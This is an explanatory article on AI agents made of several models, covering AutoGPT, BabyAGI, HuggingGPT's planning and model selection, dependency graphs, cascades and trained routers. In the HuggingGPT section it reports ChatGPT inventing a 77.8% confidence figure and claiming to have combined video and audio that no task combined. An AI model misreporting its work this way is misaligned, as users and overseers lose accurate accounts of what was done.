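# Small specialised models as components of autonomous AI agents

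## What is an agent made of several models?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and repeats this until a task is done. An agent planning a trip might search for flights, read the results, check a calendar and draft an email. Most agents use a single large, general-purpose model for every decision. Some divide the work among several models, so that one plans and others, often far smaller and trained for one narrow job, carry out the steps. Developers hope that many steps are easy enough for these cheaper models to do well.

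### Models, prompts and tools

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a function, f: L → Δ(L), where L is the set of all texts up to some maximum length and Δ(L) is the set of probability distributions over those texts. The model gives each possible reply a probability, and the software draws one reply from that distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, and text outside it has no effect on the reply.

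A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and people usually measure its size by counting them. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a chosen task. Unlike prompting, it changes the parameters.

A model on its own only produces text. To do anything else, it needs ordinary code to read that text and act on it. A tool call is text in an agreed structure, typically a function name and its arguments, which the code recognises and runs. In an agent, this code runs in a loop. It sends the model a goal and the history so far, runs the tool call in the reply, adds the result to the history, and sends everything again.

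*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) defines a language model as small if it fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough there to serve one user's agent, and as large otherwise. The definition has no fixed parameter count because better hardware would make any number outdated, but according to the paper, most models under 10 billion parameters would qualify as small in 2025.

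### One cycle of AutoGPT

AutoGPT made the loop famous. According to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*, Toran Bruce Richards released it on 30 March 2023. An early project page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, describes a program "driven by GPT-4", then OpenAI's strongest model, that chains the model's "thoughts" together to pursue whatever goal the user sets. AutoGPT is now outdated, but its parts are easy to see, and many later agents have the same ones.

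The user typed in a name for the agent, a short description and a few goals. AutoGPT's code placed these inside a long fixed prompt, which Weng (2023) reproduces in *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents*. The prompt contained instructions to save important information to files, because the model's short-term memory held only about 4,000 words, and to work without help from the user. It then listed twenty commands, such as searching Google, browsing a website, writing to a file, running a Python script, sending a tweet, doing nothing and declaring the task complete. It ended with a template for the reply in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that programs can read.

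The template had two parts. The model filled in "thoughts" with its current idea, the reasoning behind it, a short plan, a criticism of itself and a summary for the user. It filled in "command" with the name of one command and its arguments. LangChain, a software library that includes its own version of AutoGPT, gives an example in which the goal is to write a weather report for San Francisco. The model's first idea is to use a search engine. Its reasoning is that short-term memory holds no current weather data, its plan is to search and then write, and its self-criticism is a reminder to check that the information is accurate and up to date.

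Only the command interacts with the outside world. The plan and the criticism are text, and they affect later steps only because the code adds them to the history that the model reads on its next call. Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents* describes a variant that makes criticism a separate step, in which a second call to the model, with a special prompt, is used to judge whether the proposed action is good or bad and why.

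AutoGPT's code next had to parse the reply, find the command and run it. The model often produced slightly broken JSON, so early versions tried a series of repairs, such as deleting stray tabs or cutting the text at its outermost braces, and as a last resort asked a GPT model to fix the text. Weng notes that a lot of AutoGPT's code dealt only with format.

The agent then repeated the cycle. LangChain's short code for the loop sends the model the goals, the message history and the memory, always ends with the same request to determine the next command, and appends the reply to the history. The history soon outgrew the context window, so the prompt included only as many recent events as fit within the token limit. The agent could look up older material in its files and in a vector store, a database that finds stored passages by similarity of meaning. Weng considered the system a "cool proof-of-concept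 demo" with quite a lot of reliability problems.

### Was AutoGPT one model or two?

AutoGPT let users set two models, a "smart" one and a "fast" one, usually GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo. AutoGPT's *Options*, the documentation for what the project now calls the Classic version, still lists both settings. The spring 2023 prompt also listed "GPT-3.5 powered Agents for delegation of simple tasks", and one of the twenty commands started such an agent.

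Accounts of how Auto-GPT divided work between its fast and smart models contradict each other. A book from Packt says that the fast model ran the thinking loop and that the smart model was called when needed to summarise websites or write code. Auto-GPT's release notes for version 0.4.4, from the summer of 2023, describe nearly the reverse, with the smart model selecting commands and the fast one doing jobs like summarising. The developers probably changed their minds, since the notes mention adjustments "to ensure the correct usage" of the two settings throughout the code and say that GPT-4 had become the smart default "once again". Users could also run everything on one model with a command-line flag.

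AutoGPT divided work between its two models crudely. The programmers assigned a model to each type of call, and the program did not check which model suited a particular step, so an easy command selection went to the same model as a hard one. Neither model was a specialist (a model trained or tuned for one narrow kind of task), and both ran on OpenAI's servers. AutoGPT therefore had the basic structure of an agent made of several models, but few of the features that make the design appealing.

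### BabyAGI: three prompts, one model

BabyAGI, which Yohei Nakajima published in the same year, is less modular than AutoGPT in the relevant sense, although it looks more so. VIPS's *BabyAGI (Original 2023)*, a reference page from an engineering school, gives the script's length as roughly 140 lines. The script keeps a list of tasks and works through them in a loop. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* splits the loop into three "chains", each consisting of a prompt template and a call to a model. The execution chain carries out the task at the top of the list. The creation chain reads the result and adds new tasks, using a prompt that opens by describing the model as a task creation AI. The prioritisation chain then reorders the list.

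An agent is made of several models only when different sets of parameters answer different calls. Several prompts to one model are several *roles*. A diagram of BabyAGI has three boxes, but the standard script sends all three prompts to the same model. *What is BabyAGI?* (Belcic and Stryker) describes a single language model plus a vector store, and VIPS describes GPT-4 as driving the whole loop. The parameters and the price per token are therefore the same in every box, and GPT-4 will tend to get the same facts wrong when ordering tasks as when creating them.

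BabyAGI and AutoGPT also differ in what decides the order of events. Belcak and colleagues separate "language model agency", in which a model directs the tool calls, from "code agency", in which ordinary controller code directs everything and calls models at fixed points. AutoGPT's model could choose any of twenty commands at any time, while BabyAGI's loop always ran through the same three stages, whatever the model wrote. Both kinds of agent can use one model or many, since a program can name a different model in each call, and one language model can serve as a tool for another.

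According to VIPS, BabyAGI "didn't solve real problems well", and its influence was in teaching developers the pattern. Nakajima has archived the original script. The name BabyAGI now refers to a framework for storing and running functions, with two experimental agents that build on themselves.

### What AutoGPT is in 2026

AutoGPT has changed even more and now sells a team of "AI experts": Max compiles lists of sales prospects, Maria writes pages for search engines, Kai sorts an inbox, and a coordinator called Otto assigns the work. Customers can use the managed service or run the platform on their own machines. The older visual builder, where users assemble an agent from blocks on a canvas, is still available for people who want to control each step.

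In AutoGPT's builder, each block that calls a language model has its own "Model" field, according to *Large Language Model (LLM) Blocks*, which probably dates from 2024 because its examples are GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3. A user can therefore choose a strong model for the block that plans and a cheap one for the block that fills in a form. The platform also connects to Ollama, a program for running open models locally. The person who builds the workflow chooses each model once, by hand. AutoGPT describes its "experts", such as Max and Maria, only by their jobs, so it is unclear whether they run on different models or on the same one with different instructions.

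### Older forms of the idea

The thought of surrounding a general model with specialists predates both programs. In 2022 Karpas and colleagues proposed MRKL, short for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language. As Weng summarises it, a MRKL system has a collection of expert modules and a general-purpose language model that acts as a router, which means that it passes each inquiry to the module best suited to it. An expert may be another neural network, or it may be a calculator, a currency converter or a weather service. For the router it makes no difference, as long as the module takes a defined input and returns a defined output. (HuggingGPT, in 2023, had ChatGPT pick from a whole public library of models in this way.)

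Karpas and colleagues also found a problem that this design still has. Even a perfect specialist is of little use if the module in front of it sends the wrong input. They fine-tuned a language model of 7 billion parameters to call a calculator and tested it on arithmetic. It did worse on word problems than on problems that stated the calculation outright, because it could not reliably extract the right numbers from the sentence.

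Researchers earlier spent several decades building cognitive architectures, programs meant to reproduce the general organisation of a mind, including memory, attention and choice of action. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) examines ten of them. The nearest to a modular agent is Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system of the 1970s. Its specialists, called knowledge sources, shared a workspace called the blackboard. When one posted a partial hypothesis there, others that could build on it became eligible to run, and a scheduler chose which ran next. The system could therefore combine very different kinds of expertise without fixing their order in advance. When Soar, another of the ten, could not choose between actions, it opened a smaller problem to settle the question, then stored the answer as a new rule so that it would not have to repeat the search.

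Modern agent programs such as AutoGPT resemble older systems such as Hearsay-II, but "ancestor" is probably too strong a word for the older systems in most cases. Some of the vocabulary suggests descent. LessWrong, a web forum where much early discussion of such agents took place, uses the term "language model cognitive architecture" and gives AutoGPT as the best-known example. Fan and Lan compare the old mechanisms with eight families of modern agent software and forty-two specialised systems. For each match, they ask whether the newer design cites the older one, shares its structure, solves the same problem by other means, or just happens to resemble it. They often find independent convergence, though they report no independent check of their classifications, so the individual verdicts are provisional. Engineers who have to coordinate specialists seem to arrive at schedulers and shared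 workspaces whether or not they have read the literature.

Liu and colleagues argue that cognitive models offer ready-made plans for connecting language models. They define such a plan as a graph whose nodes are models or tools and whose arrows show where each node's output goes. One of their examples, the Modular Agentic Planner, has six modules, including one that breaks up the task, one that proposes actions and one that watches for errors. The graph doesn't specify whether the six modules are different models, so a designer could use the same model at every node.

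### Three arrangements that look alike

Three quite different designs can all go by the description "many experts working together".

**One model can fill several roles.** BabyAGI is a simple example. MetaGPT, which imitates a software company with a product manager, an architect and engineers, can work this way too. The roles differ in their prompts, and perhaps in the tools and history each receives, but they share one model, so replacing it changes the model for every role.

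In this arrangement, **at least two models of different sizes or training** answer calls, each with its own set of parameters. A large model might plan while an 8-billion-parameter model writes the tool calls and a third, which is not a language model, detects objects in images. The developer can retrain, replace or switch off one model without changing the others. The models exchange ordinary data, usually text, that a person could read. This is what "an agent made of several models" means here, and the other two arrangements matter only where someone might mistake them for it.

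Many large models contain **mixture-of-experts layers**, which consist of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small gate that sends each token to a few of them, say two out of eight. Despite the name, nobody assigns these experts a subject. They are trained together with the gate and the rest of the network, and the layers pass long lists of numbers to each other. A developer uses the whole network as one model, sending it a prompt and getting back a reply, and cannot send a request to an individual expert.

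Mixture-of-experts models complicate the word "small". A model that has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them on any one token computes about as fast as a 3-billion-parameter model, yet all 30 billion normally have to sit in memory. Under Belcak and colleagues' definition, it is small only if the whole model also fits on the user's device.

These arrangements can also be combined. The planner in an agent of several models may itself be a mixture-of-experts model, and it may play two roles, drafting a plan under one prompt and criticising it under another. In a borderline case, the developer keeps one base model fixed, trains a small set of add-on parameters for each task, and swaps the sets in as needed. This counts as several models by the test of whether different parameters answer different calls, although the models share most of their parameters.

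## How is a request divided into planning, model selection and execution?

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song et al., 2023) handles planning, model selection and execution in separate stages, and its prompts are public. It connects ChatGPT to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models along with descriptions of what they do. Most of the models it uses are specialists, for jobs such as finding objects in a picture or reading text aloud. ChatGPT makes the plan, chooses a specialist for each step and writes the final reply.

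Suppose that a user uploads a photograph and types "copy the pose in this picture and draw a girl reading a book".

### One request through four stages

HuggingGPT's code first puts the request into a planning prompt, along with the earlier conversation, the 24 task types the system supports and a few sample requests with their plans. ChatGPT has to reply with a list of tasks in JSON. Each task has a type, an id number, the ids of any tasks it depends on, and arguments, which are the inputs it needs. For this request the list has two tasks.

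| task | id | dep | args |
|---|---|---|---|
| pose-detection | 0 | −1 | image: e3.jpg |
| pose-text-to-image | 1 | 0 | text: "a girl reading a book"; image: `<resource>-0` |

A −1 under "dep" means the task depends on no other task. Task 1 needs a drawing of the pose, which does not exist yet when ChatGPT writes the plan, so the plan uses the placeholder `<resource>-0` for whatever task 0 produces.

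This plan is one of the samples in the prompt. (The sample request asks for an HED image, a drawing of a picture's edges, but the plan detects a pose instead, which looks like a mistake.) The samples matter more to a weaker planner. GPT-3.5 picked the right task type for 43.31% of simple requests when the samples covered two types, and for 52.83% when they covered ten. GPT-4 improved only from 65.59% to 67.52%.

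The next step is to select a model for each task. The code discards every model of the wrong type, ranks the rest by number of downloads and keeps the top K, because the descriptions of all the relevant models would not fit in one prompt. It puts the descriptions of those K models into a second prompt, and ChatGPT replies with the id of one model and a reason for the choice.

Downloads are a crude way to make that shortlist. Shen and colleagues say only that they reflect popularity and quality "to some extent", and a popular model may still be wrong for a given request. In one of their printed examples, a user asks for a dubbed video of an astronaut, and HuggingGPT uses a speech model with "es" in its name, the usual code for Spanish, to read an English sentence. The model fitted the type of task, which does not specify a language. *HugSelect* (Joonbakhsh, Adalı and colleagues, 2026) calls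 filters based on popularity "scalable but shallow". It ranks 71,274 Hugging Face models by their described functions, practical constraints and what users report about them. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the described functions contributed most to finding suitable models. That supports HuggingGPT's first filter, by type of task, more than its second, by downloads. Later systems often train a router to choose the model.

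In the execution stage, ordinary code runs the pose detector, replaces the placeholder with the resulting file and passes the file and the text to the image generator. Tasks that don't depend on each other run at the same time. HuggingGPT keeps local copies of some common or slow models and calls the others over the internet. The local copies respond faster.

In the last stage, ChatGPT receives the request, the plan, the chosen models and their outputs, and writes a reply. This can require judgement when the models disagree. In another of the printed examples, a user asks what animal is in a picture and what it is doing, and three models process the image. The classifier's top answer was a tiger, with a score of 0.89, but the captioning model described a zebra lying on a rock. A visual question-answering model scored "sitting" at 0.83 and "laying down" at 0.74. ChatGPT replied that the tiger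 was lying down, with 77.8% confidence, a figure that appears in none of the three outputs. It may have been right about the tiger, but it had no rule for settling disagreements between models. In the astronaut example, ChatGPT wrote that it had combined the video with the audio, although the plan had no task for combining them.

A plan with *n* tasks takes about *n* + 2 calls to ChatGPT: one to plan, one per task to choose a model, and one to reply. The request for a girl reading a book therefore needs four calls to a large model to run two specialists.

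### How well did HuggingGPT work in 2023?

Shen and colleagues tested planning separately because the later stages depend on it. They collected 3,497 requests and had GPT-4 write the reference plans, which makes this larger test hard to trust. People labelled none of the single-task requests, so the 67.52% above means that GPT-4's output, using HuggingGPT's prompt, matched its own labels only about two-thirds of the time.

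In a smaller but more informative test, experts wrote plans for 46 complex requests. Of these, 24 needed a sequence of steps and 22 needed a branching graph. GPT-4 planned 41.36% of the sequences and 58.33% of the graphs correctly. GPT-3.5 scored 18.18% and 20.83%, and Vicuna-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 7.45% and 10.12%.

These scores measure only whether the plan named the right types of task, so a plan with the wrong arguments could still pass. With so few requests, each percentage for GPT-4 is uncertain by roughly 20 points either way. Oddly, GPT-4 did better on graphs, which ought to be harder. The researchers used GPT-4 to judge graph plans in the larger test, because several different plans can be right. If they did the same here, GPT-4 was judging its own plans.

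Three experts also judged the whole system on 130 requests. They picked three to five task types from the list before writing each request, so HuggingGPT should have been able to handle all 130.

| Model in control | Plan could run | Plan was rational | Model choice was rational | Request succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91.22% | 78.47% | 84.29% | 63.08% |
| Vicuna-13b | 79.41% | 58.41% | not reported | 15.64% |
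| Alpaca-13b | 51.04% | 32.17% | not reported | 6.92% |

"Rational" here means that the plan or the choice of model made sense for the request. For GPT-3.5, multiplying the rates for planning and model selection gives 0.7847 × 0.8429 ≈ 0.66. About 66% of requests would then still be on track after these two stages, and execution and the final reply would account for only about three more percentage points of failure.

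That reading assumes that planning errors and selection errors are independent, but they may not be, because a confusing request can cause both. Without the assumption, the share of requests with both a rational plan and a rational choice could range from about 63%, if the two errors never occur in the same request, to about 78%, if they overlap as much as possible. In the second case, the last two stages would have lost about 15 points.

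Vicuna-13b completed far fewer requests than its planning score suggests. Assuming a request can succeed only with a rational plan, nearly three-quarters of the requests it planned rationally still failed. A weak model in control can also fail after planning, when it chooses the specialist models and writes the reply.

Small models have improved a great deal since then, at least on parts of the job. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* reports that xLAM-2-8B, Salesforce's 8-billion-parameter model, surpassed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at tool calls. But writing one correct tool call is easier than planning a whole task, so this result does not show that a model of that size could replace ChatGPT in HuggingGPT.

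### Planning first, planning again, or not planning

HuggingGPT and ReWOO, both from 2023, fix the whole plan before running anything. In ReWOO, a model drafts the plan with placeholders for the results, code runs the tools, and a short final step writes the answer. Planning everything first suits requests whose steps are clear from the start. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, points out that code or a person can check such a plan, estimate its cost and approve it before any tool has an effect.

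A fixed plan fails when a result is unexpected. If the photograph contains no person, the pose detector returns nothing useful, and HuggingGPT has no stage at which ChatGPT could detect this and request another picture, because ChatGPT receives the results only when it writes the reply. HuggingGPT's task list also cannot express a condition, such as "translate the document first if it is in French". Since ChatGPT never chooses an action based on an earlier result, HuggingGPT is barely an agent in the strict sense.

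ReAct has no separate plan. The model alternates between a short piece of reasoning and a tool call, and it chooses each step after reading the previous result, so it can respond to an unexpected result at once. This suits tasks whose later steps can't be known in advance, such as finding the cause of a software fault.

This method needs a model call for every step, and each step has to wait for the one before. *BatchDAG* (2026) calls this the sequential bottleneck, and *GRAFT* (2026) notes that the method relies on a strong model. The model also has to reread earlier results at each step. If each result adds *r* tokens, the model has read *r* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens of old results by the end of *n* steps, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading.

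*KAIJU* (2026) estimates that a full tool description takes about 200 tokens. A ReAct agent needs the full description of every tool in each call because it might have to fill in any tool's arguments. A separate planner only needs to know what each tool is for, which takes about 30 tokens per tool. With 50 tools, the descriptions take up 10,000 tokens in each ReAct call, compared with 1,500 in the planning call.

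ReAct can also get stuck in an endless loop. Shen and colleagues warn that one wrong prediction can cause this in a step-by-step agent, and Nowaczyk recommends hard limits on the number of steps and the budget for each tool.

Agents that make a plan and then revise it fall between these two designs. BabyAGI revises its plan after every task. Revising that often takes a lot of computation, and the agent may keep changing its plan without finishing anything. Nowaczyk suggests borrowing a rule from belief-desire-intention, an older tradition of agent research, in which an agent keeps to its plan while the plan's conditions hold and reconsiders only on a definite trigger, such as new evidence or a failed check. The triggers are hard to choose, because the agent keeps replanning if they are too sensitive and follows an outdated plan if they are not sensitive enough.

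LLMCompiler starts each tool call as soon as its inputs are ready, and it can also replan. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes how the system plays Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player has to make 24 out of four numbers. When none of the proposed moves reaches 24, the system sends the most promising partial results back to the planner, which makes a new plan from them.

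No single design did best in every comparison. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, LLMCompiler succeeded more often than ReAct but took longer because it spent time planning. *KAIJU* reports that its planned mode improved relative to ReAct as tasks became more complex, while planning was mostly overhead on simple ones. That mode also used a cheaper model for some later stages, so planning was not the only difference. The later comparison with single strong models addresses whether separate planning makes an agent more accurate.

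### A list or a dependency graph

Unlike a plain list, which runs from top to bottom, a dependency graph records which steps need which results. *GAP* (2025) defines it in the usual way, as a directed acyclic graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of subtasks and an edge from *i* to *j* in E means that subtask *j* needs the output of subtask *i*. The graph must be acyclic, meaning that no chain of edges leads back to its start, because two subtasks that waited for each other would never begin. Two subtasks can run at the same time if no path connects them.

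HuggingGPT's plan is written as a list, but the "dep" field holds the edges that make it work as a graph. *OrchDAG* (2025) still uses almost the same four fields, but its placeholders are more precise because they can point to one named part of an earlier output.

The time saved depends on the shape of the graph. Tasks run as a list take the sum of their times. In a graph with enough computers, task *j* finishes at F(*j*) = *t*(*j*) + max F(*i*), where *t*(*j*) is the time task *j* takes and the maximum is over the tasks it waits for, or zero if there are none. The plan finishes when its last task does, so the total time is that of the slowest chain of dependent tasks.

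Shen and colleagues show a longer version of the pose request, in which the user also wants a spoken description of the new picture. HuggingGPT split it into six tasks: detecting the pose, generating the picture, finding objects in it, classifying it, captioning it and producing speech. Suppose these take 2, 10, 1, 1, 2 and 3 seconds, the three tasks that examine the new picture can run together, and the speech needs only the caption. Running the tasks as a list would take 19 seconds, and running them as a graph would take 17. The graph saves little time because most of the work has to be done in sequence. If a user asked for captions of 50 photographs, at 2 seconds each, a list would take 100 seconds and a graph about 2.

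Graphs are harder to get right, however. *TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested models on naming the right tools and on linking them correctly. It scored both with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. On tools based on Hugging Face tasks, GPT-4 scored 81.54 for naming tools and 54.70 for linking them. Mistral-7b, a small open model, scored 65.96 and 21.91. GPT-4 also wrote the benchmark's requests, which may have helped its scores, but every model in the paper's results scored lower on links than on tools.

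A missing edge can make a task start before its input exists, while an unnecessary edge only makes it wait. Code can catch some mistakes, such as a cycle or an edge that feeds a sound file to a model that takes images, but it cannot easily detect that the caption describes the old picture when the user wanted it to describe the new one. A list handles undeclared dependencies better because every earlier result already exists by the time a task runs. For three or four steps that mostly follow each other, a list is probably the better choice.

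### Control by code or by a model

HuggingGPT mixes the two kinds of control. Its code always runs the same four stages in the same order, while ChatGPT chooses the tasks in the plan and the models that carry them out.

Control by code suits work that repeats, such as processing invoices. The programmer knows which models the program will call and when, and can test each one. This arrangement also leaves the most room for small models. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* suggests that when code controls the agent, every language model in it could be a small specialist, whereas when a model is in control, a large one would direct small ones. But code handles only the cases the programmer thought of, so it may have no step for reading an invoice that arrives as a photograph of a handwritten note.

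A model in control can respond to the note because it can choose any tool in any order. It can also skip a necessary step, stop too early, or call a tool that does not exist. *KAIJU* reports that in its planned mode, the code kept the work going without needing prompts that told the model to persist.

Most of the practical advice is to let a model propose actions and let code decide which ones run. Nowaczyk illustrates this with an imagined agent that looks after the batteries of a fleet of autonomous vehicles. A planner suggests a cause for an overheating battery and proposes a simulation. A router turns the proposal into a specific tool call, and code checks the arguments before running it. The agent may reduce the vehicle's power only if the simulation predicts too much risk, and that command has to be reversible. If a check fails, the agent does nothing except call a person. These checks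 catch malformed or forbidden actions, but they can miss a well-formed, permitted action that is a bad idea.

The time available also affects the choice of design. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) work through four hypothetical systems. They choose a simple fixed chain for a system that has 60 seconds to help a nurse prioritise emergency patients. For a system with four hours to assess a business loan, they choose a central coordinator that delegates the work. They call this pattern a law, but "rule of thumb" seems fairer because it rests on four design exercises.

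Huang and Zhou also suggest that the planner can be a cheaper model than expected, with specialised prompts for the executors. In HuggingGPT, however, success collapsed when a weaker model was the controller, and KAIJU uses its stronger model for planning and the cheaper one for later stages. A cheap planner may be enough when plans hardly vary, but open-ended requests seem to justify paying for a stronger one.

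### Which of HuggingGPT's problems have later models eased?

Shen and colleagues list four limitations. The plan depends heavily on the language model and may be neither workable nor the best available. The repeated calls to ChatGPT take time. The prompt can hold only a limited number of model descriptions. The language model sometimes fails to follow its instructions, which can crash the program.

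The limit on prompt length has eased the most. In 2023, a context window of 32,000 tokens counted as long, but Huang and Zhou now treat windows of up to 2 million tokens as within the normal range. HuggingGPT could fit far more candidate models into its selection prompt today, though each extra description still adds expense and processing time.

Badly formatted output is also less of a problem now. HuggingGPT had to raise the probability of curly brackets to make ChatGPT more likely to produce JSON. Developers can now list a model's tools in a dedicated part of the API and get back a structured call, though a correctly formatted call can still name the wrong tool.

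Planning has improved along with the models, but even a better planner can't predict results that depend on the outside world. The delay also remains, as LLMCompiler's slower runs on WebShop show. A developer who replaces ChatGPT with a newer model in the same design still pays for *n* + 2 calls.

Shen and colleagues built HuggingGPT partly because language models at the time worked mainly with text and needed other models to handle pictures and sound. Many leading models now accept images and speech directly, and some can also produce pictures. A user who wants a picture of a girl reading a book in the pose shown in a photograph can often upload the photograph to one such model and ask. A developer who still divides that request among several models needs another reason, such as cost.

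## How does the system choose which model handles a step?

HuggingGPT picks each specialist model by its written description, but a description is a poor guide to whether a model will get a particular request right. The most direct way to find out is to run a cheap model on the request.

### Trying the cheap model first

A cascade sends each request to a cheap model first, then passes it to a more expensive one if the answer fails a check. FrugalGPT (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2024) is an early cascade for language models. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes FrugalGPT as working up from small models to large ones.

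With two models, the expected cost of a request is:

small call + check + (1 − share accepted) × large call

In a hypothetical cascade, a call to the small model costs 1 unit, the check costs 0.5 and a call to the large model costs 20. If the check accepts 70% of the small model's answers, the average request costs 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.5, compared with 20 for sending everything to the large model. The cascade is cheaper as long as the check accepts more than 1.5/20, or 7.5%, of the answers. But if the check rejects the small model's answer, the request costs 21.5 and the user has to wait for both models.

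The check will sometimes accept a wrong answer, and this lowers accuracy. Suppose that out of 100 requests it accepts 70 of the small model's answers, of which 63 are right, and the large model answers 24 of the other 30 correctly. The cascade gets 87 right. If the large model would have got 67 of the accepted 70 right, it would have scored 91 on its own. In general, the change in accuracy is the share accepted multiplied by the small model's accuracy minus the large model's, both measured on the accepted requests. Here that is 0.7 × (63/70 − 67/70), a loss of 4 percentage points.

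A stricter check raises the average cost but sacrifices less accuracy. If it accepted only 50 answers, and the large model would have done no better on those 50, the cascade would score the full 91 at an average cost of 11.5. Rejecting a right answer usually just wastes money, but accepting a wrong one puts an error into the agent's history, where later steps may rely on it.

A cascade suits steps whose results are easy to check. Code can run tests on a program or confirm that a tool call has valid arguments. For a summary or a plan, the developer may have to rely on a second model's score or the first model's own confidence, and either can be wrong. The check also has to come before any action the agent can't undo, such as sending an email, because escalating to a better model afterwards won't help.

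### Predicting which model will suffice

A trained router chooses a model before any of them has answered. RouteLLM (Ong et al., 2024), an early example, chooses between a small model and a large one. It learned from preference data, which are records of which of two answers was marked as better.

Many later routers learn from records of right and wrong answers instead. The developer runs every candidate model on thousands of requests whose answers are known, then trains the router to estimate *p*(*m*), the probability that model *m* will answer a new request correctly. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, write the choice as picking the model with the highest value of

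U = (1 − λ) × *p*(*m*) − λ × *c*(*m*)

where *c*(*m*) is the model's cost on a standard scale and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much cost matters. At λ = 0 the router considers only accuracy. To take another invented case, let a small model have a 70% chance of being right at a cost of 0.05, and a large one a 90% chance at a cost of 1. The router picks the large model only if λ is below about 0.17.

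A router sends each request to only one model. If it sent the same 70% of requests to the small model as in the cascade example, the average cost would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7, plus the cost of running the router. The router can be tiny. Most routers first turn the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Li and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter embedding model with one of 22.7 million parameters and found no significant difference in the routers' performance.

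In this example, the router saves only 0.8 units compared with the cascade, and it has less information because it must assess the small model without an answer to check.

### Do trained routers beat simple baselines?

Some do, by a little. Li and colleagues tested routers that choose among 20 models of about 7 billion parameters each, using 15 sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, code and logic. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores.

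| How the model was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.79 |
| RouterDC | 61.33 |
| Best single model for every request | 68.01 |
| GraphRouter | 70.29 |
| EmbedLLM | 71.24 |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.88 |
| Avengers | 71.94 |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.10 |
| Oracle | 91.64 |

The oracle is an imaginary router that always picks a model that will answer correctly, if there is one. The best real router, Avengers, beat the best single model by about 4 points and fell about 20 points short of the oracle. It is also one of the simplest methods in the table, since it mainly sorts requests into clusters and needs no neural-network training. RouterDC did worse than using one model for everything.

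The four best routers score close to what choosing one model per dataset achieves. Li and colleagues suggest that much of what routers learn may be coarse, such as the difference between a mathematics question and a coding question. Avengers succeeded on only 24.6% of the 410 requests that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly.

Li and colleagues also tested cost, using 13 much stronger models. The baseline was GPT-5, the best single model in the pool. The top routers improved on its average accuracy by up to 4%, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. These are the best results from each router's range of settings, so a developer who has to choose a setting in advance may do worse. FrugalGPT and HybridLLM, another early system that chooses between two models, had trouble saving money without losing accuracy. OpenRouter, a commercial service, scored 24.7% below GPT-5, but the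 comparison isn't quite fair because OpenRouter selects from its own pool of models.

Lu and colleagues found even smaller differences between methods when they compared 21 routers on five benchmarks. A nearest-neighbour router, which finds the most similar past requests and uses the model that did best on them, averaged 76.95%, while the top router, Zooter, averaged 77.01%. On a typical benchmark, the five best methods were within about a quarter of a point of each other. Even the best versions of any router were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle.

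The routers get similar scores but make different choices. Two of the better ones could disagree on as many as 70% of requests, but the number that only the first got right was roughly equal to the number that only the second got right. Most of the gap between the routers and the oracle came from hard requests, which few of the models could answer. These made up 9% to 16% of requests on four of the benchmarks and 43% on the fifth, and they accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap. On these requests, the routers kept choosing the models with the best overall records, although the models that could answer them were spread much more evenly across the pool.

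Lu and colleagues increased the training set from 23,027 requests to 302,371, used a larger embedding model and fine-tuned it for routing. These changes improved eight routers by only 1.24 points on average, leaving them 13.27 points below the oracle. The nearest-neighbour router, given the same data and embedding model but no fine-tuning, matched their average.

The oracle's score is a generous target because it includes lucky guesses. If ten models guessed at random on a question with four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time, and the oracle would be scored as correct. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) criticises the study that introduced the oracle router in 2023 for relying on averages biased in this way. Lu and colleagues tested for luck by sampling each answer ten times and taking the majority result, which reduced the oracle's accuracy only from 82.7% to 81.7%. Luck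 therefore explains little of the gap on that benchmark, though a model that consistently picks the right option for a bad reason would still count as correct.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a router needs more information than the request alone, such as the beginning of a model's answer or the model's confidence after a first attempt. A cascade already uses that kind of evidence, but FrugalGPT's results against GPT-5 show that it helps only if the check evaluates it correctly.

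For a developer with a fixed set of recurring steps, a simple router over a few well-chosen models is probably enough. Li and colleagues found that each model added to the pool helped less than the one before, and that a small pool of the strongest models could offer more than a larger one chosen at random. Speed may matter more than a small gain in accuracy. On τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, they estimated that Qwen3-Thinking took 262.1 seconds and GLM-4.6 took 32.4 seconds, at similar accuracy and cost.

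Most of this evidence comes from standalone questions. In an agent, the right model for a step also depends on what has already happened, such as whether a cheaper model has just failed at the same task. A router that receives only the latest request lacks this information.

### ToolOrchestra: a small model that calls larger ones

An orchestrator runs the whole task and decides at each turn which tool or model to call next. The easiest way to build one is to give a strong general-purpose model a list of other models and prompt it to use them well. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) found that this works badly.

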